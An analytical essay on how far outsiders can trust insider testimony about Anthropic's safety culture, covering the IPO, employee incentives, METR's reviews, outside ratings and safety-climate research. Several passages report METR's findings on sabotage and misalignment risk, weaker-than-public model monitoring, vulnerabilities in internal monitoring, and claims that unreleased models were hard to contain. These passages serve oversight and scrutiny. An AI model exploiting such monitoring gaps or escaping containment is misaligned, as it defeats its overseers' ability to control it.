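Newcomers who care mainly about money probably object less to a profitable release. But they don't have the altruist's bias that Zarkesh described, so they may see some problems more clearly and be quicker to say, for example, that the company's strategy makes no sense.

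The prospect of owning shares may discourage new employees from raising concerns. Many of the people at Anthropic in September hadn't yet worked the six months it takes to own any. Someone in her fourth month has a strong reason to wait until her seventh before raising a concern that might annoy someone.

### What Anthropic told investors about its staff

The prospectus has about 94 pages on risks. Nolan reports that in one warning, Anthropic told investors that many employees joined for its safety mission, and that morale could fall and people could leave if they felt the company wasn't living up to its values.

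Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that morale has fallen. It does show that Anthropic thinks its employees' opinion of its conduct is important enough to mention to investors. That gives employees some power. Hobart makes the general point that a company consists of people, and owning it doesn't make it easy to get them to do things they don't want to do.

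Staff also have a formal vote through a special class of shares that Anthropic created for employees other than the founders. These shares carry no claim on profits and can vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz is probably referring to them when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, the founders would have to persuade many employees before they could overrule the trust, which is meant to protect the mission. Whether that is a real safeguard depends on who the employees are, and that is changing quickly as the company grows. The arrangement doesn't seem to let employees overrule the founders.

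Readers disagree about how frank the prospectus is. The columnist Dave Lee called it an "anti-sell", a pitch designed to put off people who are a poor fit (Lee, in *Anthropic's 'anti-sell' S-1 on Businessweek Daily*). Mowshowitz thinks it understates the danger. He says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and makes itself sound less willing to make sacrifices for safety than it is. He also understood the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

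Five weeks later the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. An employee who had read the prospectus as a final statement of what her leaders would accept might have wrongly concluded that asking for a delay was pointless.

### Securities law and the share price

US law limits what a company can say publicly while it prepares to sell shares, because publicity can count as an improper offer. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft prospectus, it said little else and cited the rule under which it made the announcement.

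Employees' posts can also complicate a public listing. Before the listing, The State of AI pointed out that a prospectus full of extinction warnings would be awkward to present to investors, while one that understated the danger would contradict what Hubinger, a serving research leader, had said publicly. A cautious lawyer might have asked Hubinger to stop posting. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, a satirical prospectus, lists the risk that employees may leave if the company stops letting them "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday".

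But Hubinger, Marks and the others replied to Coxon in September, when the draft had been with the regulator for three months. Their replies are good evidence that securities law didn't stop senior people at Anthropic from warning about AI in general.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade, specific objections may be harder to raise than general warnings. Anthropic has told investors that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who says so reveals nothing new. An employee who posts that the monitoring of an unreleased model doesn't work could reveal information that would move the share price. Anthropic also has a new reason to restrict such information inside the company, since employees could trade on it.

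The listing also gives employees some protection. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud. An engineer with evidence that Anthropic told investors a safeguard worked when it knew otherwise might be able to rely on the Act, even if the danger was too small to count as catastrophic under California law.

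Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two days after the company put the size of the offering at 825 million shares. The sale was the largest of its kind ever. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but Nolan reported nine days later that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at that first close would have had a little under $600,000 left. None of the coverage attributes the fall to anything an employee said, but people who have just lost that much may be unhappy with a colleague who gives investors another reason to sell.

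Shareholders can't outvote the founders on most matters, so they would have to pressure Anthropic in other ways. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on governance, told The Information that investors have great power because the company must keep them happy to go on raising money for chips and data centres. He asked what would happen once the share price fell. So far Anthropic has responded to a fall by going ahead with its delay, and the shares rose on the day of the announcement. An engineer who wants to slow down can cite that response, though one day's rise doesn't settle the question.

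A large financial stake doesn't silence everyone, either. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor who used to attend Anthropic's board meetings without a vote, has posted repeatedly that AI and Anthropic are advancing too fast for society to control. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reposted part of a New York Times article about his unease on the day the listing was expected to make his stake worth billions. Moskovitz was already a billionaire and doesn't work at Anthropic, so he risked little by criticizing it harshly.

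Current staff have been more careful since September. Those who told Mills in November that they feared executives would choose profits spoke anonymously. The recent critics who gave their names had already left the company, including Zarkesh and Coxon, who spoke at a protest outside the San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing. The listing may have made staff more cautious, or they may have been careful because accusing executives has always been riskier than warning about AI. The shares have traded for less than three weeks, too short a time to tell.

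### The case that growth has helped

Objecting can be hard even in a small company. In a company of forty, an employee who contradicts a founder may have to eat lunch with him an hour later. Vendrov had plenty of access to his colleagues but lost every argument.

He might have found more allies in a larger company. If one employee in 200 has a particular worry, someone who has it at a company of 40 is probably alone. At a company of 5,300, about 26 others would share it, though they would have to find one another on Slack.

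Anthropic can now employ people whose job is to look for problems. It has separate leaders for alignment science, safeguards and cognitive oversight, and the 100 or so engineers it plans to move to safety work would outnumber its entire staff in late 2022. These people need less courage to object because their managers expect them to. There is some risk that other employees will rely on them to notice problems.

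Formal procedures help employees who don't know a founder. A newcomer in a distant office can file a noncompliance report that must reach the board. Growth also brought legal duties, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 alone passed the annual threshold for the strictest parts of California's AI law.

The company can also afford to act on concerns. At the end of June it had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its operations brought in more cash than they used. It had no such reserves when it held back the first Claude in 2022.

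Mowshowitz, who has criticised Anthropic severely, still wrote in October 2026 that it had a "relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". His view is an outsider's, but it describes the company at its present size.

### When the work runs short

Yegge says people at Anthropic don't fight because there is plenty of work for everyone. If he is right, their openness may not last, because they will start competing once the work runs short, and someone fighting for a project has a reason to hide its faults.

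Revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters of 2026, with no sign of a shortage. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, still high by most companies' standards, while the number of people sharing the work kept rising.

Claude could cause a shortage of jobs at Anthropic even if the business does well. According to 凤凰网, executives had hoped to limit hiring because Claude was taking over more of the internal work and they wanted to avoid layoffs. If the company eventually needs fewer people, an engineer worried about her job will have to decide whether to report a fault in the system that might replace her, and her colleagues may suspect her motives if she does.

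## Can outsiders check what insiders say?

Mills's anonymous sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models that have been difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Newspaper readers can't check this claim, but a reviewer whom Anthropic has let inside can ask for the test results.

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's work in this way several times since 2025. Its reviews are the best available check on what insiders say about the company's models and safeguards, though not on how the company treats people who complain.

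### What a reviewer can see

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft of its report on the risk that its models could act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic also shared internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. METR agreed that the risk was very low.

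In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a speaker from Anthropic said that METR had no financial relationship with the company and could request information directly from many parts of it. Anthropic also had its own "alignment stress testing team" check the facts and write a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. A draft internal review can show what employees objected to before anyone had settled on an answer, which former employees such as Vendrov have to reconstruct from memory.

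A reviewer can also check how the company reports its own employees' opinions. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from models automating research was therefore very low. Most of the relevant tests were no longer informative because the model had become too good at them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

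METR (2026) concluded in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the company's conclusion on the evidence in the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

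The miscount was small and may have been an honest mistake. But a reader with only Anthropic's summary of the survey could not have found it. METR expected the company to revise the public report, so an outsider's objection apparently led to a change, at least in the text.

### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

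The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report, without logs or interviews, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication. The company redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

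Jurkovic and colleagues were harsher about the methods. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is weaker evidence if the same methods might have produced it even if the risk were higher.

They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to METR's list of publications, one of its staff had already spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

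The withheld examples matter a good deal for judging testimony, because without them the public report made the monitoring look better than it was. An employee who had read the full report would have had good reason to sound more worried than an outsider who trusted the public version. Anthropic says it relies on employees with access to the full report to speak up if the redactions hide too much. In this case METR spoke up publicly, and Anthropic let it.

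The review is also consistent with what Hubinger and Marks said in September about the limits of existing alignment methods, since METR attributed little of the low risk to alignment training. It does not confirm what Mills's sources said in November about unreleased models, because it assesses the risk as of July.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wanted them to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

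Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

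METR's six team members have company equipment and a place to work. Their access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). If so, the six may now know more about the dangers of Anthropic's models than most of its employees do, and probably far more than Coxon did.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* pointed out that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. Both are right, and the first results show how much the power to redact matters.

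Those results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

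Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, which it could have blocked entirely, and a great deal from the later one, after it had given up its veto. It hadn't necessarily become more secretive, because the October reviewers had read one report, while the later team had seen extensive internal data, so there was more to protect. Information about how to speed up AI research could help a less careful rival, but it could also help the public judge whether Anthropic is moving too fast, and Anthropic decides which matters more.

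METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kind of information is missing, which they seldom know with an anonymous source. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes, but outsiders can't repeat a judgement based on evidence they can't see.

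On the same day, METR published a companion review of the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they could plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already. An engineer at Anthropic who had argued in July that the company was nearing such a threshold would now have an outside assessment to support her.

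### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered "No" a month before the team's access began. He argued that METR has too few people and is too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away any authority METR has.

To support his second point, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

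In its October review, METR called Anthropic's central safety document far from adequate, which is some evidence against the idea that it goes easy on the company. The ties between them could even help METR get information from insiders. An Anthropic engineer may tell a friend at METR about a worry that she would never mention to a stranger from an accounting firm. But the friend may then hesitate to publish something that would hurt her. People at METR and Anthropic may also agree about AI risk because they have talked to one another, so their agreement may not be fully independent.

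METR may be able to solve its staffing problem by hiring, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it. That would be embarrassing after such a public promise, and Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But the risk of embarrassment is a weaker protection than a law, and it would probably be weakest when the evaluators had found something serious. METR judged the risk to be low in every verdict described here, so nobody has yet seen how the arrangement works when METR concludes that Anthropic should stop.

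Even so, outside review has already led Anthropic to examine itself more closely. The company found the fourth of its 2026 test incidents while assembling transcripts for METR.

### Judgements from a greater distance

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including governance and accountability. The panel relied on published material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic got a C+ overall, the best result of the eight.

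The grade is now a year old. It came out about two weeks before Anthropic published its policy on noncompliance reports, and nearly three months before the company dropped its commitments to pause. It also has the same limit as Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety policies, because the panel could judge what a company had written about whistleblowing but could not see what happened to whistleblowers. The companies filled in the questionnaire themselves, so it doesn't remove that limit.

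On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety judged the company more harshly, calling it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop the commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

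Anthropic's standing defence of its strategy is that if it held back alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. The strength of that defence depends on how careful Anthropic and its rivals really are, and a signature can't establish that. The signatories included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They presumably didn't all mean the same thing by "safe".

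People can sign a statement without inspecting the company it criticizes. Both of this statement's main grounds were public, so readers can assess them directly instead of relying on the number of signatures. Coxon had already made the charge about racing in September, and his thread may have persuaded some of the signers. The statement therefore shows that many outsiders find the criticism convincing, but it adds little evidence about what happens at Anthropic.

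The statement doesn't contradict METR either, because METR concluded that risk was low for particular models at a particular time, while the statement was about what the company is trying to build.

### What evaluators can learn about fear

Some of the Washington Post's sources feared retaliation. An outside check on whether people at Anthropic have reason to be afraid would be very useful, but the reviews of Anthropic in METR's list of publications all cover the company's models, monitoring or risk reports.

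The evaluators' new access may not help much with this. It is similar to the risk assessment team's access, and that team has little reason to read personnel files. If a manager had moved an engineer to a worse project after she objected to a release, the evaluators could read every log about the model and never come across her case.

An employee could tell METR's evaluators herself, since they work in the same offices, but her colleagues might see her doing it. She would also know that OpenAI had fired Korbak, METR's contact there. Anthropic's promise not to retaliate might not cover the conversation unless she could also treat it as a formal report. There are only six METR evaluators for more than 5,000 employees, so most staff may never speak to one.

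METR might still have grounds to look into this, because Amodei said that evaluators should verify whether the company keeps its commitments, and the promise not to retaliate is one of them. Evaluators could ask to see the noncompliance reports and find out what happened to the people who signed them. Anthropic has already informally shared some information with METR about how staff use the reporting system.

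This would reveal something about employees who complained, but nothing about those too frightened to. A confidential survey by an outsider could reach some of them if it avoided the faults METR found in the survey of 16 staff. Counting a blank answer as a "no" would be especially bad in a survey about retaliation, because the most frightened people may be the most likely to leave the question blank.

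## How reliable is insider testimony of this kind?

METR's evaluators can check what an insider says about a model, but they may never learn whether an engineer is afraid of her manager. Outsiders depend on what people at Anthropic decide to tell them about such things. Even honest, well-informed insiders can give readers a wrong idea of the company.

### Who speaks, and what they have at stake

Employees who speak publicly may not be typical. Shortly before he joined Anthropic in November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that he seemed to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person there, leaders included. A reader who knew the staff only through his essays would have overestimated how worried they were.

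He also wrote that he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct or to speak out every time he disagreed with it, which gives readers a reason not to infer much from his silence. Thousands of his colleagues posted nothing about Coxon's thread, and nobody can tell how many of them agreed with it.

Critics mention equity more than any other source of bias. One Anthropic employee, who had made a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, wrote on a public forum that they could not remember ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought that friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know were much stronger influences than equity.

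The employee also said that giving the shares away wouldn't remove the bias, because many colleagues plan to donate to similar causes, and someone who cares about those causes wants Anthropic to do well even if they own no shares. A pledge therefore doesn't show that a person is impartial, though it is evidence that they aren't greedy.

Loyalty can make insiders' accounts misleading even when they contain nothing false. When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about Anthropic's links to effective altruism, she called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Daniela Amodei's husband co-founded one of the movement's best-known grant-makers and had joined Anthropic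 in January 2025. Nolan also reported that many early employees came through the movement. Amodei and Askell knew the company extremely well, but they gave a less accurate picture of it than an outsider could assemble from public facts.

Unhappy former employees can mislead in the other direction. Vendrov subtitled his more critical essay "an attempt to narrativize", and wrote it after he had spent two weeks back in the San Francisco area and fled to New Mexico. He admits he doesn't know what Anthropic's founding moment was, but likes to imagine it. His theory of the founders' motives is therefore much weaker evidence than his memories of what colleagues told him.

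### What they can see, remember and repeat

Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months, on one kind of research. Few people there see much more of the company than that. Vendrov describes today's Anthropic as having "many silos and secrets" and says he has very little idea what happens there overall. A current engineer could truthfully say that her manager welcomes objections without knowing whether other managers do.

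Insiders may also misremember events. Vendrov had become a critic of Anthropic by the time he wrote down his memories of it. Someone in his position may honestly remember a slightly awkward moment as a warning sign because he now knows how things turned out for him.

Confidentiality makes testimony vaguer. Sharma, for example, could publish a letter about values but not his two documents about the company. Former employees are less likely to be free to describe a concern the more closely it relates to a particular model or safeguard. Vagueness is therefore only weak evidence that someone has nothing specific to report, though it isn't evidence that they do.

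Some employees also need the company's approval before they publish. Under terms he settled before joining, Carlsmith needs Anthropic's sign-off for public writing about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informally updated. These terms are fairly generous for a company to offer, but they let Anthropic review his first-hand accounts of his work there, which an outsider couldn't write.

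The communications staff evidently tolerate harsh general statements. In the post he showed them before publication, Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic had "a serious chance" of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it. He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

Journalists have ties of their own. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, admitted that Coxon's thread initially made little impression on him because people in "the bubble I inhabit" had been giving similar warnings for years. His engagement could make him go easy on the company, but a reporter surrounded by people in AI may also fail to notice that something they all take for granted is news to everyone else. Readers can allow for Newton's tie because he discloses it, which they can't do for a friendship between a reporter and an anonymous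 source.

Testimony can also change when other people repeat it. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei insisted that Coxon had not been mainly concerned about Anthropic. Coxon, whose first post had accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, disavowed Amodei's account almost immediately. So8res is a critic of the company, but Coxon's correction was public, so readers can check it. An anonymous source couldn't publicly correct such an account without giving up anonymity.

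### Explanations that outsiders never hear

Anthropic has made several decisions that look bad from outside, such as seeking investment from Gulf governments. A commenter on a long critique of the company pointed out that its leaders had probably explained each of these decisions to the staff, who found the explanations convincing. The leaders may have been right, or they may be persuasive people who know things their employees don't. The staff would be satisfied either way, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the leaders were right.

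An Anthropic employee replied that a coordinated deception was extremely implausible, partly because the company is full of people who had left OpenAI in protest at that sort of conduct. The employee thought outsiders should worry more about well-meaning leaders who hold biased beliefs, describe events selectively without noticing, or lose track of something in a large organisation. This is a good defence of the leaders' honesty, but it doesn't make the staff's agreement more reliable, because an engineer who is alert to lies may still believe someone who is sincere but wrong.

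Vendrov describes his own experience of this. While he was deciding whether to join, he told a co-founder that the government wouldn't do anything about AI until far too late. The co-founder disagreed, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that he spoke to them regularly and had their trust. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join. The co-founder may well have been telling the truth, but Vendrov had no way to check.

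Staff also defer to colleagues in other departments. When someone publicly asked a former Anthropic researcher about the company's policy work, he said he had heard some gossip but wasn't confident he understood any of it, and he didn't consider policy his area. He would still bet that Anthropic would push harder than any other lab for policies he supported. Others in the discussion worried that if many technical people reasoned this way, nobody inside would notice the company lobbying against sensible rules. One said that a surprising number of people at policy organisations considered Anthropic's policy work mostly unhelpful, though that was also hearsay.

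If a hundred engineers approve of the lobbying because they trust the policy team, outsiders learn little from their approval beyond what the policy team thinks. Engineers can reasonably trust specialists on a subject they haven't studied. Staff do not always defer, however, and reportedly pushed back over SB 1047 in 2024.

### What ten reassuring statements are worth

Probabilities make it easier to see how much a statement should change a reader's mind. The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

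Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's safety culture is healthy or unhealthy. An employee then says, "Concerns are welcome here." In a healthy culture, an employee might say this with probability 0.9. In an unhealthy one, many people would still say it, because they are loyal, cautious or lucky in their manager, so suppose the probability is 0.7. The reader should multiply the odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

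new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.7)

Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 7, so the probability of a healthy culture rises from 50% to only 56%.

Ten such statements would be much stronger evidence if the ten people had formed their opinions independently. Multiplying the odds by 9/7 ten times would give about 12 to 1, or just over 92%. But Anthropic chose these people in similar interviews, and they listen to the same talks and read each other's notebooks. If their ten statements are only as informative as three independent ones, the probability is 68%. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, it is 56%.

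In the same example, an employee who denied that concerns were welcome would be more informative than one who said they were. If every employee either says this or denies it, a denial has a probability of 0.1 in the healthy culture and 0.3 in the unhealthy one, so it would lower the reader's estimate that the culture is healthy from 50% to 25%.

A statement against interest can have a much larger effect. Hubinger, for example, has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Assume a 50% chance, before hearing this, that it is true. If the person who leads alignment science would say it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, the odds that it is true rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

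| What the reader hears | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person says concerns are welcome | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Ten people say so, independently | 0.9 each | 0.7 each | 92% |
| Ten people say so, worth three independent statements | 0.9 each | 0.7 each | 68% |
| One statement against interest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |

The 86% applies only to what the speaker could see. Hubinger would know whether a plan for alignment existed, but he might not know whether a manager in another department had moved an engineer to a worse project after she complained. His candour about alignment is no reason to think he would know about it.

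The 0.1 is also debatable. Grim statements about AI are normal at Anthropic, so making one is less risky there than it would be at a bank. If a research leader would say such a thing with probability 0.3 even when it was false, perhaps because pessimism sounds responsible, the reader's confidence should rise only to 67%.

Ten months before Hubinger, Carlsmith wrote that no AI developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. That supports Hubinger's testimony, but the two men aren't independent witnesses, because Carlsmith knew Hubinger and said in the same post that he approved of Hubinger's work at Anthropic.

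### Two dozen sources and 5,000 employees

Suppose, generously, that 24 of Mills's sources worked at Anthropic and all thought its strongest models were too dangerous to release. A persistent reporter could find 24 such people whether 200 or 3,000 of the company's 5,000 employees held this view, and her article might read the same either way.

How a reporter finds her sources matters more here than how many she finds. If she picked 24 employees at random from the staff list and all of them agreed, she could be 95% confident that at least 88% of the staff did too. If only 12 agreed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. But reporters can't draw names from a staff list. They talk to people willing to take a risk, who may then introduce them to friends with similar views.

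The same reasoning applies to the nearly 40 people who gave Yegge a much more positive account. He had friends at the company, and people who enjoy their work may be more willing to describe it to a friend.

A small number of credible people can still establish that a debate exists. They can also offer arguments that readers can judge without knowing whether 24 people at Anthropic agree or 2,400. For example, one researcher told Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many of today's safety methods will then stop working.

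### Do workers' opinions predict accidents?

Researchers in older industries have tested whether staff opinions are any guide to danger. They use the term "safety climate" for employees' perceptions of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices, which a survey can record.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Groups of workers who rated their safety climate better went on to have fewer injuries, with a correlation of −0.24, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect one. The ratings account for about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups. If two groups were picked at random, the one with better ratings would have fewer injuries about 58% of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

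The strength of the relationship probably varies a lot between workplaces. The researchers' 95% range runs from −0.65 to +0.18, so in some places good ratings may predict nothing. The ratings also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period, so testimony from Anthropic's staff may be a weaker guide to a catastrophe several years away.

Past injuries predicted ratings slightly better, at −0.29, than ratings predicted later injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found the reverse, with −0.33 for future injuries and −0.22 for past ones, so it's unclear which link is stronger. But workers evidently base their opinions partly on what has already happened. Some of the confidence among Anthropic's staff may come from its models not having caused a catastrophe yet.

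Beus and colleagues calculated the figures of −0.24 and −0.29 from the shared opinions of whole groups. The link between individuals' opinions and past injuries was weaker, at −0.16. In another meta-analysis, *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley and colleagues also found that injuries were more strongly associated with a group's shared perceptions than with one person's. Beus and colleagues could find only one study of whether an individual's opinion predicts later injuries. Nearly everything outsiders have from Anthropic is the opinion of individuals who chose to give it.

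Of the things these surveys measure, workers' belief in their managers' commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries. Mills's sources doubted executives' commitment to safety. If an independent survey found the same doubt across Anthropic, that finding would deserve serious attention.

### What people leave unsaid

Workers keep quiet about injuries as well as opinions. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees leave up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or losing an incentive. This silence may distort research on safety climate, because a workplace where people are afraid to report injuries could have poor safety climate ratings but few recorded injuries.

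Anthropic's shares are also a valued incentive, and an employee can hide a doubt about a model more easily than a factory worker can hide a broken wrist. But an AI researcher can probably find another job faster than most factory workers can, so they have less to fear from an angry manager.

People also keep quiet when they aren't afraid. In 2013, 31 of the 76 pilots and crew members in a Dutch air force helicopter squadron completed a survey of its safety culture. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) compared the survey with the findings of the accident investigation.

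In the survey, staff had described the squadron as open and good at balancing its missions against safety. The investigators found that the co-pilot had noticed the light post but decided not to mention it because it seemed far enough away. The pilot also noticed it and changed course without discussing it with the crew. Another of the air force's helicopters had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier. A promise not to retaliate would not have led the co-pilot to speak up, since the co-pilot apparently just thought the light post wasn't worth mentioning. An engineer at Anthropic who sees an odd log could make the same mistake.

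The staff weren't always too positive. They thought squadron members could turn down a risky training mission but wouldn't, yet the crew had refused a parking spot it considered unsafe.

Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* similarly compared a 2003 staff survey at Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, with two investigations of a serious gas blowout there in 2004. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, Antonsen also found that the survey and the investigations led to opposite conclusions.

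These two cases show that sincere people can describe their workplace as safer than an investigation later finds it. They can't show that good ratings generally predict accidents, because in both studies the researchers could make their comparison only after an accident. A squadron that rated itself highly and then flew safely for ten years would have no accident report to compare with its survey. Investigators also know that an accident happened when they assess a workplace, and the Dutch investigators concentrated on the crew.

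Even a good record on ordinary injuries can be falsely reassuring, because a company can prevent falls and cuts while neglecting the rare failure that kills many people at once. BP had emphasized workers' personal safety before its Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The danger from advanced AI is more like that explosion than an ordinary injury.

Interviews can catch some of what questionnaires miss. Rolfsen's *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* found differences between the questionnaires and the interviews in a 2010 study of Norway's rail administration, and argued that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration then put considerable effort into improvements, but a 2011 follow-up concluded that these suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were supposed to fix,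 so a company can act on what its staff say without solving the problem.

The US National Academies still recommend regular assessments and consider them promising as early signs of trouble, alongside incident records. That seems about right for Anthropic too. Staff opinion is worth collecting, but it is a modest guide to danger even when researchers collect it properly.

### Grading five accounts

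The table shows grades for one claim from each of five accounts. Access means how much the speaker could see of what they described, and corroboration means support from people or documents independent of the speaker. The grades are judgements, and other readers might move some of them up or down a step.

| Account and claim | Access | Cost to the speaker | Specificity | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
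| Avasare: staff argue openly with Amodei | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Coxon: Anthropic is racing irresponsibly | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Hubinger: there is no plan for aligning superintelligence | High | Medium | High | High |
| Zarkesh: colleagues set a very high bar for risking the lead | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Mills's sources: executives may choose profits over safety | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

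Avasare risked nothing by making this claim, but it is probably true, since people with different reasons for talking describe the same habit. His account rates only medium for specificity because he described one argument without saying what it was about.

Coxon gave up shares, but in four months in pretraining he saw little of how the company handles safety. His colleagues' replies support what he said about fear more than his accusation of irresponsibility.

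Zarkesh had nearly two years to observe his colleagues, and he named policies that readers can look up. Coxon made a similar remark about suspicion of OpenAI, which supports part of Zarkesh's explanation, but no one has independently described the decisions in which Zarkesh felt the bar was too high.

Mills's sources could lose their jobs if their employers identified them, and some had direct knowledge of the models. Their fear about executives is harder to assess because it concerns a choice the executives may not have faced yet. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next model is some evidence against that fear, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if safety required a year's delay.

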